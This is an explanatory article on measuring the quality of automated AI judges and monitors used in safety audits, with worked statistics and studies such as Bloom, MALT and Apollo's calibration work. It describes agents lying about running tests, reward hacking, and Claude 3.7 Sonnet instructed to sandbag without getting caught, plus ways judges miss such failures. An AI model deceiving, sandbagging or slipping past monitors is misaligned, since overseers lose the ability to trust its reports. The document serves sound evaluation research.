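# How the quality of automated judges is measured, and what it means for AI safety decisions

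## What an automated judge does and what it can get wrong

An automated judge is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that reads another model's output and decides whether it shows some characteristic. This might be deception, compliance with a harmful request, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Developers and safety researchers rely on judges because a thorough test of a modern model produces more text than people can read. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it described the model as its most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit and compared the new model's scores with those of three other Claude models. Judges produce scores of this kind. If the judge errs, the comparison may be wrong, and so may any release decision based on it.

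Researchers usually call the method "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The name goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues looked for a cheap substitute for human raters of chatbots. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, pairs of answers to open-ended questions. Its choices agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But whether a model deceived somebody is closer to a question of fact than of preference, and a judge that is good at predicting preferences may not be good at judging facts. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the benchmark built from human preferences and near the bottom on the one built from objectively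 correct answers.

Safety work now uses judges in four main ways. In a benchmark, a judge's verdicts on test conversations determine the model's score, such as the share of harmful requests it complied with. In a behavioural audit, an AI system runs the tested model through many invented scenarios, and a judge scores the resulting conversations. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri works this way, and the company says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). In monitoring, a judge reads what deployed agents (models that act through software tools) have done. Anthropic lists automated monitoring of internal use among the evidence in one of its alignment assessments. In training, the judge's score is the reward, so the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge rates highly.

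### One judgement, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to repair a program, and the agent reports that all the tests passed when it never ran them. The judge receives the transcript, which is the record of that session, and a rubric, which contains the written criteria for judging it. Here the rubric would define what counts as deception and what does not, perhaps with an example of each. Sometimes the judge also receives a reference, such as a correct answer to compare against. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) usefully defines a judge as one model combined with one prompt, so rewording the rubric creates a new judge even if the model stays the same.

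An automated judge produces a verdict and, usually, a rationale of a few sentences. A program then has to extract the verdict from the text, and this step can fail. Biskupski and Kleber asked 37 models for an explanation and a label such as "harmful" or "not_harmful" in a fixed machine-readable format, and dropped seven that could not produce it in at least 90% of their responses. They also had to drop three OpenAI models, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, because content filters blocked the material that the judge was supposed to read. These are old models, and newer ones probably make fewer formatting errors. The filter problem is more serious for safety work, because the text to be judged is often the kind that filters are meant to block. Whoever runs the test must then either discard the unjudged transcripts or count them as clean, and either choice can change the reported rate.

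The judge's rationale is weak evidence about what drove its verdict. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in a position paper, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, that studies of judges' explanations had tested whether the explanations were coherent or stable, but not whether they were faithful, meaning whether they reflect how the model reached its verdict. A rationale that quotes the agent's false claim about the tests still helps a human reviewer, who can look the claim up.

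A judge's verdict can be a yes or no on whether the characteristic is present, or a severity score for how much of it there is. Someone has to pick a threshold to turn a score into a yes or no. In Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, the judge reads each transcript and scores the presence of a behaviour from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counts the transcript as an instance if it scores 7 or more. The share of transcripts that reach 7 is the "elicitation rate", the headline figure for a model. A 7 therefore counts the same as a 10, while a 6 doesn't count. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues write in *Bloom* (2025), the tool's technical report, that because of this threshold they care more about whether the judge agrees with people at the extremes of the scale than across all of it. Lowering the threshold to 6 would keep every transcript already flagged and add more, some of them real instances and some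 false alarms.

Some uses of a judge's scores don't need a threshold. According to Anthropic, Petri's judge scores each conversation on several dimensions and puts the most worrying ones first for people to read. For this use, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values.

In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues made this format famous. It suits questions of preference but is a poor way to measure how often something happens. If both answers deceive the user, the judge can still pick a winner, so a developer could not learn how often either model deceives from even a thousand such choices. Zheng and colleagues noted a practical drawback too. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. But they also warned that single-answer scores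 may shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a judge gives a yes/no verdict on each of 10,000 transcripts, 200 of which contain deception. It flags 80% of the deceptive transcripts and 3% of the honest ones.

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 160 (true positives) | 40 (misses) | 200 |
| Not deceptive | 294 (false alarms) | 9,506 (correct negatives) | 9,800 |
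| Total | 454 | 9,546 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of deceptive transcripts that the judge flags, 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest transcripts that it flags, 294 out of 9,800, or 3%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how common deception is, provided the transcripts in each row stay similar in kind.

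Precision runs down a column. It is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain deception, here 160 out of 454, or 35%. A reviewer who opens the flagged pile will find an honest transcript nearly two times out of three. This surprises people, since a false-positive rate of 3% sounds small. But it is 3% of a very large number. Prevalence, the true share of transcripts with deception, is only 2%, and the honest transcripts outnumber the deceptive ones by 49 to 1. With p for prevalence, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

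precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

With a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 3% and a prevalence of 2%, the judge's precision is 35%. If the prevalence is 20% and the judge's error rates stay the same, precision rises to 87%. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence in the set of transcripts used to measure it.

### Accuracy, completeness and reliability

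Accuracy is how closely the judge's verdicts match the correct ones, which in practice means reference labels, usually from human readers. The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that are right. For the judge in the table, that is 9,666 out of 10,000, or 96.7%. A judge that never flagged anything would score higher, at 98%, because it would be right about all 9,800 honest transcripts, but it would miss every deceptive one. The two error rates therefore have to be reported separately.

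Completeness has no settled definition in research on judges. Researchers also call it recall, coverage or comprehensiveness, and do not always mean the same thing by these terms. In the most demanding sense, it is the share of all instances, across every relevant criterion, that the judge finds and reports. Recall at the level of whole transcripts is narrower. If the coding agent told five lies in one session and the judge flagged the session because of one, the verdict would be accurate and the session would count fully toward recall, but a developer trying to fix the agent would not learn about the other four lies. A judge can just as easily be complete but inaccurate. If it flagged every transcript and every statement in it, it would catch all the deception but also raise 9,800 false alarms.

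Reliability is how far verdicts stay the same when only irrelevant things change, such as a repeat run or a paraphrase of the rubric. An accurate judge can still be unreliable. Suppose the judge in the table has an 80% chance of flagging each deceptive transcript and a 3% chance of flagging each honest one, independently on every run. Each run would produce about 160 true positives and 294 false alarms, but only about 128 of the deceptive transcripts would be caught in both of two runs, and only about nine of the false alarms would recur. Someone who reads only the overall rate would not notice the problem, but someone who investigates individual agents would get a largely different list from each run.

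A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeat-run reliability they measured, 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers, it scored 0.289 for agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That was the third-lowest result among the 21 judges. Part of its consistency came from favoring one answer position. When the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in that position about 69% of the time, whereas an impartial judge would have chosen it 50% of the time. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent when the order changed, but warned that consistency may not imply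 accuracy.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a fault like this. Norman and colleagues treat position bias as a failure of validity that repeat runs cannot detect. Chehbouni and colleagues treat it as a failure of reliability, because a small, irrelevant change alters the result. The second reading better fits the definition above, which covers any irrelevant change. By that definition, Qwen 3 8B is reliable across repeats but unreliable across orderings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" more broadly still, to cover four properties, including the validity of the judgement. A claim that a judge is "reliable" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what its author varied.

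### Whether the rubric captures the characteristic at all

All of this assumes that the judge is valid, meaning that it measures the right thing. Chehbouni and colleagues take the concept of validity from measurement theory, which social scientists developed to check whether their scores for things like democracy or intelligence measure those things. The theory distinguishes between a loose everyday concept, a researcher's precise definition of it, the procedure that produces scores, and the scores themselves. A measurement is valid when the scores accurately reflect the definition. Random error, which scatters results from one run to the next, reduces reliability, while systematic error, which pushes results the same way every time, reduces validity.

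A rubric that reads "flag any false statement the agent makes" would catch the lie about the tests. It would also flag an honest mistake about a file name, and it would miss an agent that said only true things but left out the one that mattered. A judge could apply this rubric without error on every run and still not measure deception. Measurement theorists call the rubric's gap a failure of content validity, which means the procedure does not cover all the relevant aspects of the concept. Content validity is the closest idea in that literature to completeness, and even a judge that reads carefully can be incomplete because of what its rubric leaves out.

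Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have studied the reliability of judges at length but their validity much less, and that adoption has outpaced research on both. They base this argument on a review of commonly cited work, not on new experiments. A later case gives it some support. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) re-examined his own earlier finding about teams of three AI agents that plan a trip together. He had given one agent a wrong destination. The judge's hallucination rate (its measure of false statements) rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when every agent could read its teammates' messages, and he had concluded that the error was spreading from agent to agent.

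The rubric told the judge to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so it flagged agents for reporting a teammate's mistake, for example by writing that the booking record named one city and the task another. Rodrigues had three judges from three companies relabel the saved outputs, this time separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. The increase disappeared when they counted only assertions (−0.02, 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to just above zero), but most of it returned when they counted mentions (+0.20). Better judges or more runs would not have helped, because the fault was in the question the judges were asked. Agents that see more of each other's messages report more of each other's errors, so the flaw inflated their side of the comparison and barely affected the other. This evidence is limited because the new labels also come from language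 models, with no human check so far, and the outputs come from a single experimental set-up. Some later trials also showed a small rise in assertions.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) claims to prove that a judge's reliability and validity place no bounds on each other. Rodrigues's judges make it easy to believe that a reliable judge can be invalid. It is harder to accept that an unreliable judge can be valid, because in classical test theory random noise limits how closely a score can track anything else, and the claim depends heavily on how validity is defined. The paper also gives a more practical warning that a judge may match the reference labels fairly often without detecting the characteristic they are supposed to record. A family of scoring rules built to ignore that characteristic altogether still reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public test sets.

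## Where the reference labels come from

An accuracy figure compares a judge's verdicts with labels that are assumed to be correct. In the table of 10,000 transcripts, exactly 200 were assumed to contain deception, but nobody running a real test knows this in advance. Someone has to label the transcripts, and mistakes in the labels distort the result. If an annotator misses a lie, the test records a false alarm when the judge catches it and a correct negative when the judge misses it too.

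### Human annotators

Reference labels usually come from people who read the transcripts. In a careful version, two or more annotators label each transcript independently, and a third person or a discussion settles any disagreements, a step called adjudication. Adjudication catches slips of attention and shows where people read the rubric differently. It can't catch a mistake that all the annotators share, such as missing a flaw in code that none of them understands. Gupta and colleagues ran into something like this when they labelled 40 transcripts by hand to test Bloom's judge. They attributed their few sharp disagreements with the judge to things like jargon-heavy transcripts and borderline behaviour open to different readings. When a transcript is very technical, the human label is not obviously better than the judge's.

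Having people read transcripts is also expensive. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, had begun using language models to monitor its test runs but had no labelled data to check these monitors against. It built MALT for this purpose, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them. METR presumes the other 8,229 are benign because it neither detected nor induced bad behaviour in them, but nobody checked them thoroughly. Based on the reviewed transcripts, it expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong.

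That would be roughly 490 transcripts that contain the behaviour but are labelled as not containing it. A perfect judge would flag all of them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%. The judge in the running example would flag 80% of these mislabelled transcripts and 3% of the rest, so its measured false-positive rate would be 7.6% instead of 3%. METR avoids the problem by reporting its monitors' results only on the reviewed transcripts.

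The labels for bad behaviour have a different weakness. To find cases of reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting the task instead of doing it), METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used some automated classification. A person then checked each case, but only the cases this search had found. An agent that cheated its way to an ordinary score without using any of the keywords could easily be absent from MALT, so a judge's failure to catch it would not be counted. The measured true-positive rate is therefore probably too high. METR also warns that the share of bad behaviour in the dataset is not a meaningful estimate of how often agents behave this way.

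### When more than one label is defensible

Suppose an agent runs half the tests, sees them pass and reports that everything works. One annotator might call this deception and another carelessness, while a third might find either label reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases like this, where more than one label can be reasonable. Evaluators usually make each annotator pick a single label (a "forced choice") and then merge the answers into one label per item, which is treated as correct. This can favour the wrong automated judge, because people and models may tend to choose differently when two labels both seem right.

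Suppose annotators must label each of 100 transcripts as honest or deceptive. Of these, 20 are clearly deceptive, 60 clearly honest and 20 borderline, and the annotators call the borderline ones honest. Judge A also calls the borderline ones honest but gets five of the clear cases wrong. Judge B gets every clear case right but calls the borderline ones deceptive.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
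| Clear cases judged correctly (of 80) | 75 | 80 |
| Borderline cases matching the annotators' forced choice (of 20) | 20 | 0 |
| Agreement with one label per transcript | 95% | 80% |
| Agreement if either label counts on borderline cases | 95% | 100% |

Judge A scores much better on the standard measure, although it made all the indisputable mistakes. Judge B's 20 borderline flags would be useful to a developer screening for anything that might be deception, but not to one counting only clear cases. Guerdan and colleagues therefore want annotators and judges to give a "response set" containing every label that could reasonably apply, so that whoever uses the judge can decide how to treat the borderline cases.

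Forced choices cannot simply be converted into response sets afterwards. Guerdan and colleagues describe the relation for a single item as

O = F × θ

Here θ is the share of raters who hold each response set, F is the probability that a rater with a given set picks each label when forced, and O is the resulting split of forced answers. If 40% of raters would accept only "deceptive", 30% only "honest" and 30% both, and the last group splits evenly when forced, then 55% answer "deceptive" (0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30). The forced answers would split the same way if 55% of raters accepted only "deceptive" and 45% only "honest". But the share who find "deceptive" defensible is 70% in the first case and 55% in the second, so a rule that flags a transcript when that share reaches 60% would flag it only in the first case. The paper proves that the response sets can be recovered from forced answers alone only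 if the task is "fully specified", meaning that its instructions tell raters what to choose when several labels fit.

In the published experiments, with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge for rating toxic comments by response sets and the second worst by forced choice. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the judge selected by one forced-choice measure had an additional error of 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1, in its estimate of the share of fluent texts. Elsewhere, the choice of measure did not change which judge ranked first.

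The datasets contained only forced human answers, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They varied how often a person who had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had measured in the judges. The experiments therefore show how badly selection can go wrong if people resemble the judges in this respect. The 31% figure is the worst result they found, not a typical one. The mechanism itself is hard to dispute, because the judges clearly differed in how they handled borderline cases.

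Their simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. If that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets and comparing, for each label, how often people accept it with how often the judge does across repeated answers. For old datasets with only forced answers, a sample of 100 items rated both ways was enough to estimate F, and judges selected this way did almost as well as those selected with complete information. Anyone who can't collect new ratings should at least compare the full spread of human answers with the judge's, instead of reducing each item to its most popular label. But response sets require more thought from annotators, and the method does not cover continuous scores.

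### Human agreement as a benchmark

If people disagree about the labels, it seems unfair to expect a judge to match them perfectly. A common benchmark is therefore how often two people agree, and Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 against this rate. A judge that agrees with one annotator as often as a second annotator does can replace the second, at least for predicting the first annotator's labels.

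A judge that is more accurate than human annotators can agree with them more often than they agree with each other, so the human agreement rate is not a ceiling on the judge's. Suppose that each annotator is right about 90% of yes/no cases and that all errors, including the judge's, are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that was right 95% of the time would agree with either of them in 86% of cases, and a perfect judge would in 90%. If three such annotators voted, the majority would be right, and a perfect judge would agree with it, about 97% of the time.

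A judge can also agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other because it shares their mistakes. If most annotators mistake a confident tone for honesty, a judge that does the same will match the typical annotator better than an unusually careful person would. The agreement figure is the same whichever explanation is right, so somebody has to read transcripts to find out. Raw agreement, like raw accuracy, also looks high when the characteristic is rare. Two people who each flagged a random 2% of transcripts would agree on 96% of them.

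### Inserting failures into real transcripts

At a prevalence of 2%, annotators would have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen transcripts to find 50 deceptive ones. Creating deceptive examples takes much less work. The most certain labels come from tasks where an agent receives a main task and a hidden, harmful side task, and code checks whether it carried out the side task. But Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes a shortage of such tasks as the main obstacle. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour and builds monitors for agents, mostly inserts failures into real coding sessions.

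Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) uses 2,904 transcripts made in this way to compare 16 models as judges. The original sessions came from Apollo's own collection and from SWE-chat, a public dataset. A language model edited each session to include one of five kinds of failure, such as a password written into the code or a deletion that the user had not authorised. A filter then removed implausible results, such as the output of a command that the agent had never issued. The judges were told which kind of failure to grade, but not what the editing model had inserted, where, or how serious it was meant to be.

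Apollo knew what went wrong in each transcript and where, because the failure had been inserted, but it also wanted severity scores from 1 to 10. The editing model was meant to produce a failure of a particular severity, but the result could be more or less severe than intended. Apollo therefore had several models score each transcript, then review and correct the scores over several rounds, and gave these models the details of the insertion. Staff adjusted this process until its labels matched their own intuitions in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand.

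That is reassuring, though less so than 99% accuracy on a blind test would be. If the staff saw the proposed score before forming their own view, they may have accepted scores they would not have chosen themselves. And if they had already used some of the 100 cases to adjust the pipeline, a good match on those cases would be unsurprising. Apollo calls the circularity of the method its most important caveat. Models made the labels, so a judge does well by agreeing with those models, whether or not they are right.

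The agenda proposes two ways to reduce this circularity, and the dataset uses both: the labelling models get information that the judge lacks and far more computing time. Recognising a failure that somebody has pointed out is certainly easier than finding it, but deciding how much it matters may not be any easier. In one transcript, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8, while the scores that Apollo gives for seven judges ranged from 2 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave the 2, had found the violation and considered it minor, so being told where it was would not have helped. Apollo thinks that either 7 or 8 was justifiable, yet a judge that answered 7 still counts as one point off. This is the problem that Guerdan and colleagues describe, here on a ten-point scale.

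Knowing about the insertion could bias the labels. A model that knows somebody planted a serious failure may score it more harshly than a model that comes across it in the middle of a long session. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were less likely than the Claude models to understate violations, but even they scored at or below the reference on average. This could mean that the judges are too lenient or that the reference is too harsh. Having people score a sample of the transcripts without seeing the pipeline's labels could help determine which.

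Inserted failures also differ from natural ones. Apollo chose how many of each kind and severity to make, so the mix may not match the failures agents produce in real use. Catastrophes are hard to insert believably, so only 45 of the 2,904 transcripts have a severity of 10, the level at which a missed failure would do the most harm.

### Models told to misbehave

Researchers can make a model behave badly and record what it does, instead of editing a transcript. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. Gupta and colleagues made ten by instructing Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show a quirk, such as becoming more and more cheerful or defending the interests of inanimate objects. For each quirk, Bloom produced 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instruction, and the researchers repeated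 this three times. The judge could not see the instructions, but its scores clearly separated nine of the ten instructed models from their baselines.

The exception was self-promotion, where the judge reported no difference between the ordinary model and the instructed one. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the two models promoted themselves about equally often. The judge had apparently been right, and the assumption that the ordinary model did not promote itself had been wrong. If the researchers had not read the transcripts, the result would have looked like a failure of the judge.

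The test labels groups of conversations, not individual ones. According to Bloom's automated summaries, one instructed model scored 7 or more in only 24% of its conversations, while an uninstructed model showed worrying emotional attachment in 40%. Labelling every conversation by the model it came from would therefore produce many wrong labels. A judge can also separate the groups without being very accurate. Suppose an instructed model shows its quirk in 90% of conversations and the baseline in 5%. A judge that missed half the instances and raised false alarms on 10% of the rest would still report the quirk in 46% of the instructed model's conversations and 12% of the baseline's. The researchers also used the same description of each quirk to instruct the model and to set up the evaluation, so the test could not show whether the description captured the concept they had in mind.

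METR looked for natural cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found none, so it also used instructed models to make 1,505 of MALT's transcripts. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught. The model often mentioned the user's instruction in its written reasoning, which would have revealed the label. METR had another Claude model delete those remarks and ran the same procedure on the reasoning in benign transcripts, so that signs of editing would not reveal the label either. A check of 100 runs found no wrong edits. METR still cautions that many of these examples are obvious, that agents may be capable of subtler sandbagging, and that some sandbagging probably leaves no sign in a transcript.

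### How many labels are enough

Even perfect labels leave sampling error. If a judge finds 45 of 50 positives, its measured true-positive rate is 90%, but another 50 would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs from about 79% to 96% at the 95% level. For a measured rate r on n transcripts, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

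When a judge finds 50 out of 50, the Wilson interval still leaves room for uncertainty, while the better-known interval, r ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n), shrinks to zero width.

| Positives found | Measured true-positive rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

With 50 positives, a developer could not tell whether the judge would miss 9 or 43 of the 200 deceptive transcripts in the running example. Halving that range takes about four times as many labels, and there are rarely that many natural examples. MALT has 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking and 32 of agents giving up early with plenty of resources left. If a judge found 29 of those 32, the interval for its detection rate would run from 76% to 97%. Bloom's 40 hand-labelled transcripts cover 12 behaviours, and about three transcripts per behaviour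 is too few to draw conclusions about any one of them.

Honest transcripts are easier to collect, and a test needs many more of them because even a small false-positive rate matters a lot when the characteristic is rare. A judge that raised no false alarms on 50 honest transcripts could still have a false-positive rate of 7%, or about 700 false alarms among the 9,800 honest transcripts in the running example. If it raised 30 false alarms on 1,000 honest transcripts, the interval for its false-positive rate would narrow to between 2.1% and 4.3%, or about 210 to 420 false alarms among the 9,800.

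The same arithmetic applies to checks on the labels. If Apollo's 100 reviewed cases were a random sample, 99 matches are compatible with a true match rate from about 95% to almost 100%. Across 2,904 transcripts, that range means between about five and nearly 160 doubtful labels. All these intervals also assume that the transcripts are independent. MALT's 10,919 transcripts come from only 403 tasks, many closely related, and a judge that misreads one attempt at a task may well misread the others. In that case the real uncertainty is larger than the calculated intervals, and labelling transcripts from new tasks will reduce it more than labelling further attempts at the old ones.

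## Measuring accuracy against reference labels

Once the transcripts in a validation set have reference labels, a developer can count how often the judge's verdicts differ from them. Researchers summarise these counts in several ways, and a judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. The judge in the running example flags 160 of 200 deceptive transcripts and 294 of 9,800 honest ones. Its score ranges from 0.35 to 0.97, depending on the measure.

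### Measures for yes/no verdicts

Raw accuracy, often called percent agreement, is higher for a judge that never flags anything (98%) than for this one (96.7%). It also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose two judges each match the labels on 900 of 1,000 answers. One makes 50 misses and 50 false alarms, so it still flags the right number of answers. The other makes 100 misses, so it flags 100 too few. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models as judges of answers from nine others and found that judges with high percent agreement could still assign very different scores. Even the best judges' scores differed from human scores by up to five points.

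Precision, which is 35% here, does not count misses. A judge that flagged only one blatant lie and missed the other 199 deceptive transcripts would have a precision of 100%.

The F1 score combines precision with the true-positive rate (TPR), so a judge needs both to do well:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

The judge in the running example has an F1 of 0.49. On a set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts, the same judge would have an F1 of 0.87, because its precision would be much higher. Biskupski and Kleber selected judges by F1 on datasets that they had deliberately balanced, requiring at least 0.85 from small models and more than 0.9 from larger ones. A small model with the running example's error rates would have met that requirement, although about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong at a prevalence of 2%. On balanced data, even a judge that flags every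 transcript has an F1 of 0.67.

Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, here 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77. It is 0 for a judge that never flags, always flags or flags at random, and it doesn't change with prevalence as long as the two rates stay the same. Its weakness is that it gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight. A judge with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 18% also has a J of 0.77, but few review teams would consider the two judges interchangeable. In the running example, the second judge would miss 10 deceptive transcripts instead of 40 but raise 1,764 false alarms instead of 294.

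Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge flags 4.54% of all transcripts, and the labels mark 2% as deceptive. If the flags fell at random, judge and labels would still agree 93.64% of the time (0.0454 × 0.02 + 0.9546 × 0.98), mostly on honest transcripts. They actually agree 96.66% of the time, so kappa is (0.9666 − 0.9364) / (1 − 0.9364) = 0.47. If half the transcripts were deceptive, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same judge would have a kappa of 0.77. Researchers conventionally describe a kappa of 0.47 as moderate agreement and 0.77 as substantial agreement, although the judge is equally good in both cases.

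| Prevalence | Raw accuracy | Precision | F1 | Youden's J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96.9% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 2% | 96.7% | 35% | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 93.6% | 87% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 88.5% | 96% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Every row describes a judge with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Kappas from different datasets therefore can't be compared directly, and a judge with a kappa of 0.5 on rare deception may be better than one with a kappa of 0.7 on a balanced set. Kappa is still useful for comparing judges on the same transcripts, where a judge that never flags scores zero. It is safest to report the four counts, because anyone can use them to calculate the other measures and work out what precision would be at a different prevalence.

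### What 90% agreement can hide

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks for AI agents. For 90 of the tasks, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which opens the files an agent has produced and passes or fails them on one narrow criterion at a time. The researchers had people grade a sample of these decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge matched the human label in 250 of 278 cases (89.9%), with a kappa of 0.75.

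Some criteria concern whether the work is correct, and others whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step. Koc and colleagues give the counts for all criteria and for the safety criteria, and the other figures in this table are calculated from those counts.

| Criteria | Raw agreement | Kappa | Judge's passes that people confirmed | Judge's fails that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
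| Correctness | 90% | 0.78 | 105 of 114 | 54 of 63 |
| Safety | 90% | 0.61 | 81 of 84 | 10 of 17 |
| All | 90% | 0.75 | 186 of 198 | 64 of 80 |

Raw agreement between the judge and human graders is the same for safety and correctness criteria. But when the judge reported a failure, the graders agreed in 86% of correctness cases and only 59% of safety cases (10 of 17). With so few safety cases, the 95% interval for that 59% runs from 36% to 78%. Even at 78%, the graders would disagree with more than a fifth of the safety failures the judge reported.

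The sample also contains a larger share of "fail" verdicts than the benchmark does, because the researchers sampled passes and fails separately. This affects agreement, kappa and the true-positive rate, but doesn't bias the confirmation rates within each kind of verdict. In the sample, the judge caught 10 of the 13 safety failures that people found. Across the benchmark, it passes safety criteria 94% of the time. If the sample's confirmation rates hold across the benchmark, every 100 safety decisions include six fails, of which about 3.5 are right, and 94 passes, of which about 3.4 are wrong. The judge would catch only about half of the real safety failures, while its raw agreement would rise to 94%. This estimate depends on just three wrongly passed cases, and the uncertainty in that number alone means the share caught could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

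Koc and colleagues say that their comparison does not establish how accurately the judge grades whole tasks. An agent passes a task only if it passes every criterion, and the median task has seven or eight. People confirmed 94% of the judge's passes on individual criteria. If errors were independent, a run with eight passes would deserve all of them only about 61% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since a run that does well on seven criteria usually does well on the eighth, but nobody graded whole runs by hand.

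### Measures for scores

A judge that gives severity scores can put transcripts in the wrong order, or it can give scores that are too high or too low. Suppose two judges score six transcripts, and a developer wants to review everything with a severity of 7 or more.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference severity | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
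| Judge B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

Judge A ranks the transcripts correctly but scores each one two points too leniently, so it flags only the last of the three serious cases. Judge B swaps two pairs of neighbouring transcripts but flags all three serious cases.

Spearman's rank correlation measures the order. With d for the difference between a transcript's two ranks and n for the number of transcripts, and no tied scores, it is

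ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Judge A scores 1. Judge B has four ranks that are off by one, so it scores 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Judge A therefore does better on this measure, even though it misses most of the serious cases.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between a judge's scores and the reference scores. It is 2 points for judge A and 0.67 for judge B, which is consistent with their performance at the threshold. But it can also mislead when serious cases are rare. If 9,800 transcripts had a reference severity of 1 and 200 had an 8, a judge that scored every transcript 1 would be off by only 0.14 points on average.

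Apollo Research reports both how well a judge ranks transcripts and how close its scores are to the reference labels, because which matters more depends on the use. Someone who wants the 50 worst transcripts needs only a correct ranking, while someone who reviews everything above 8 needs accurate scores. Judge A's leniency is easy to correct, because lowering the threshold to 5 would flag exactly the right three transcripts. A developer can only discover this by comparing scores with reference labels, and the correction only works if the judge is lenient by about the same amount across transcripts.

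### Bloom's hand-labelled transcripts

Gupta and colleagues tested the judge in Bloom by comparing its scores with their own on the 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. They labelled the transcripts only after they had finished designing the judge's instructions, so they could not have adjusted the instructions to fit these labels. But they had refined the instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they acknowledge that this probably helped both models rank highest. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model would be the best judge if each had instructions written for it.

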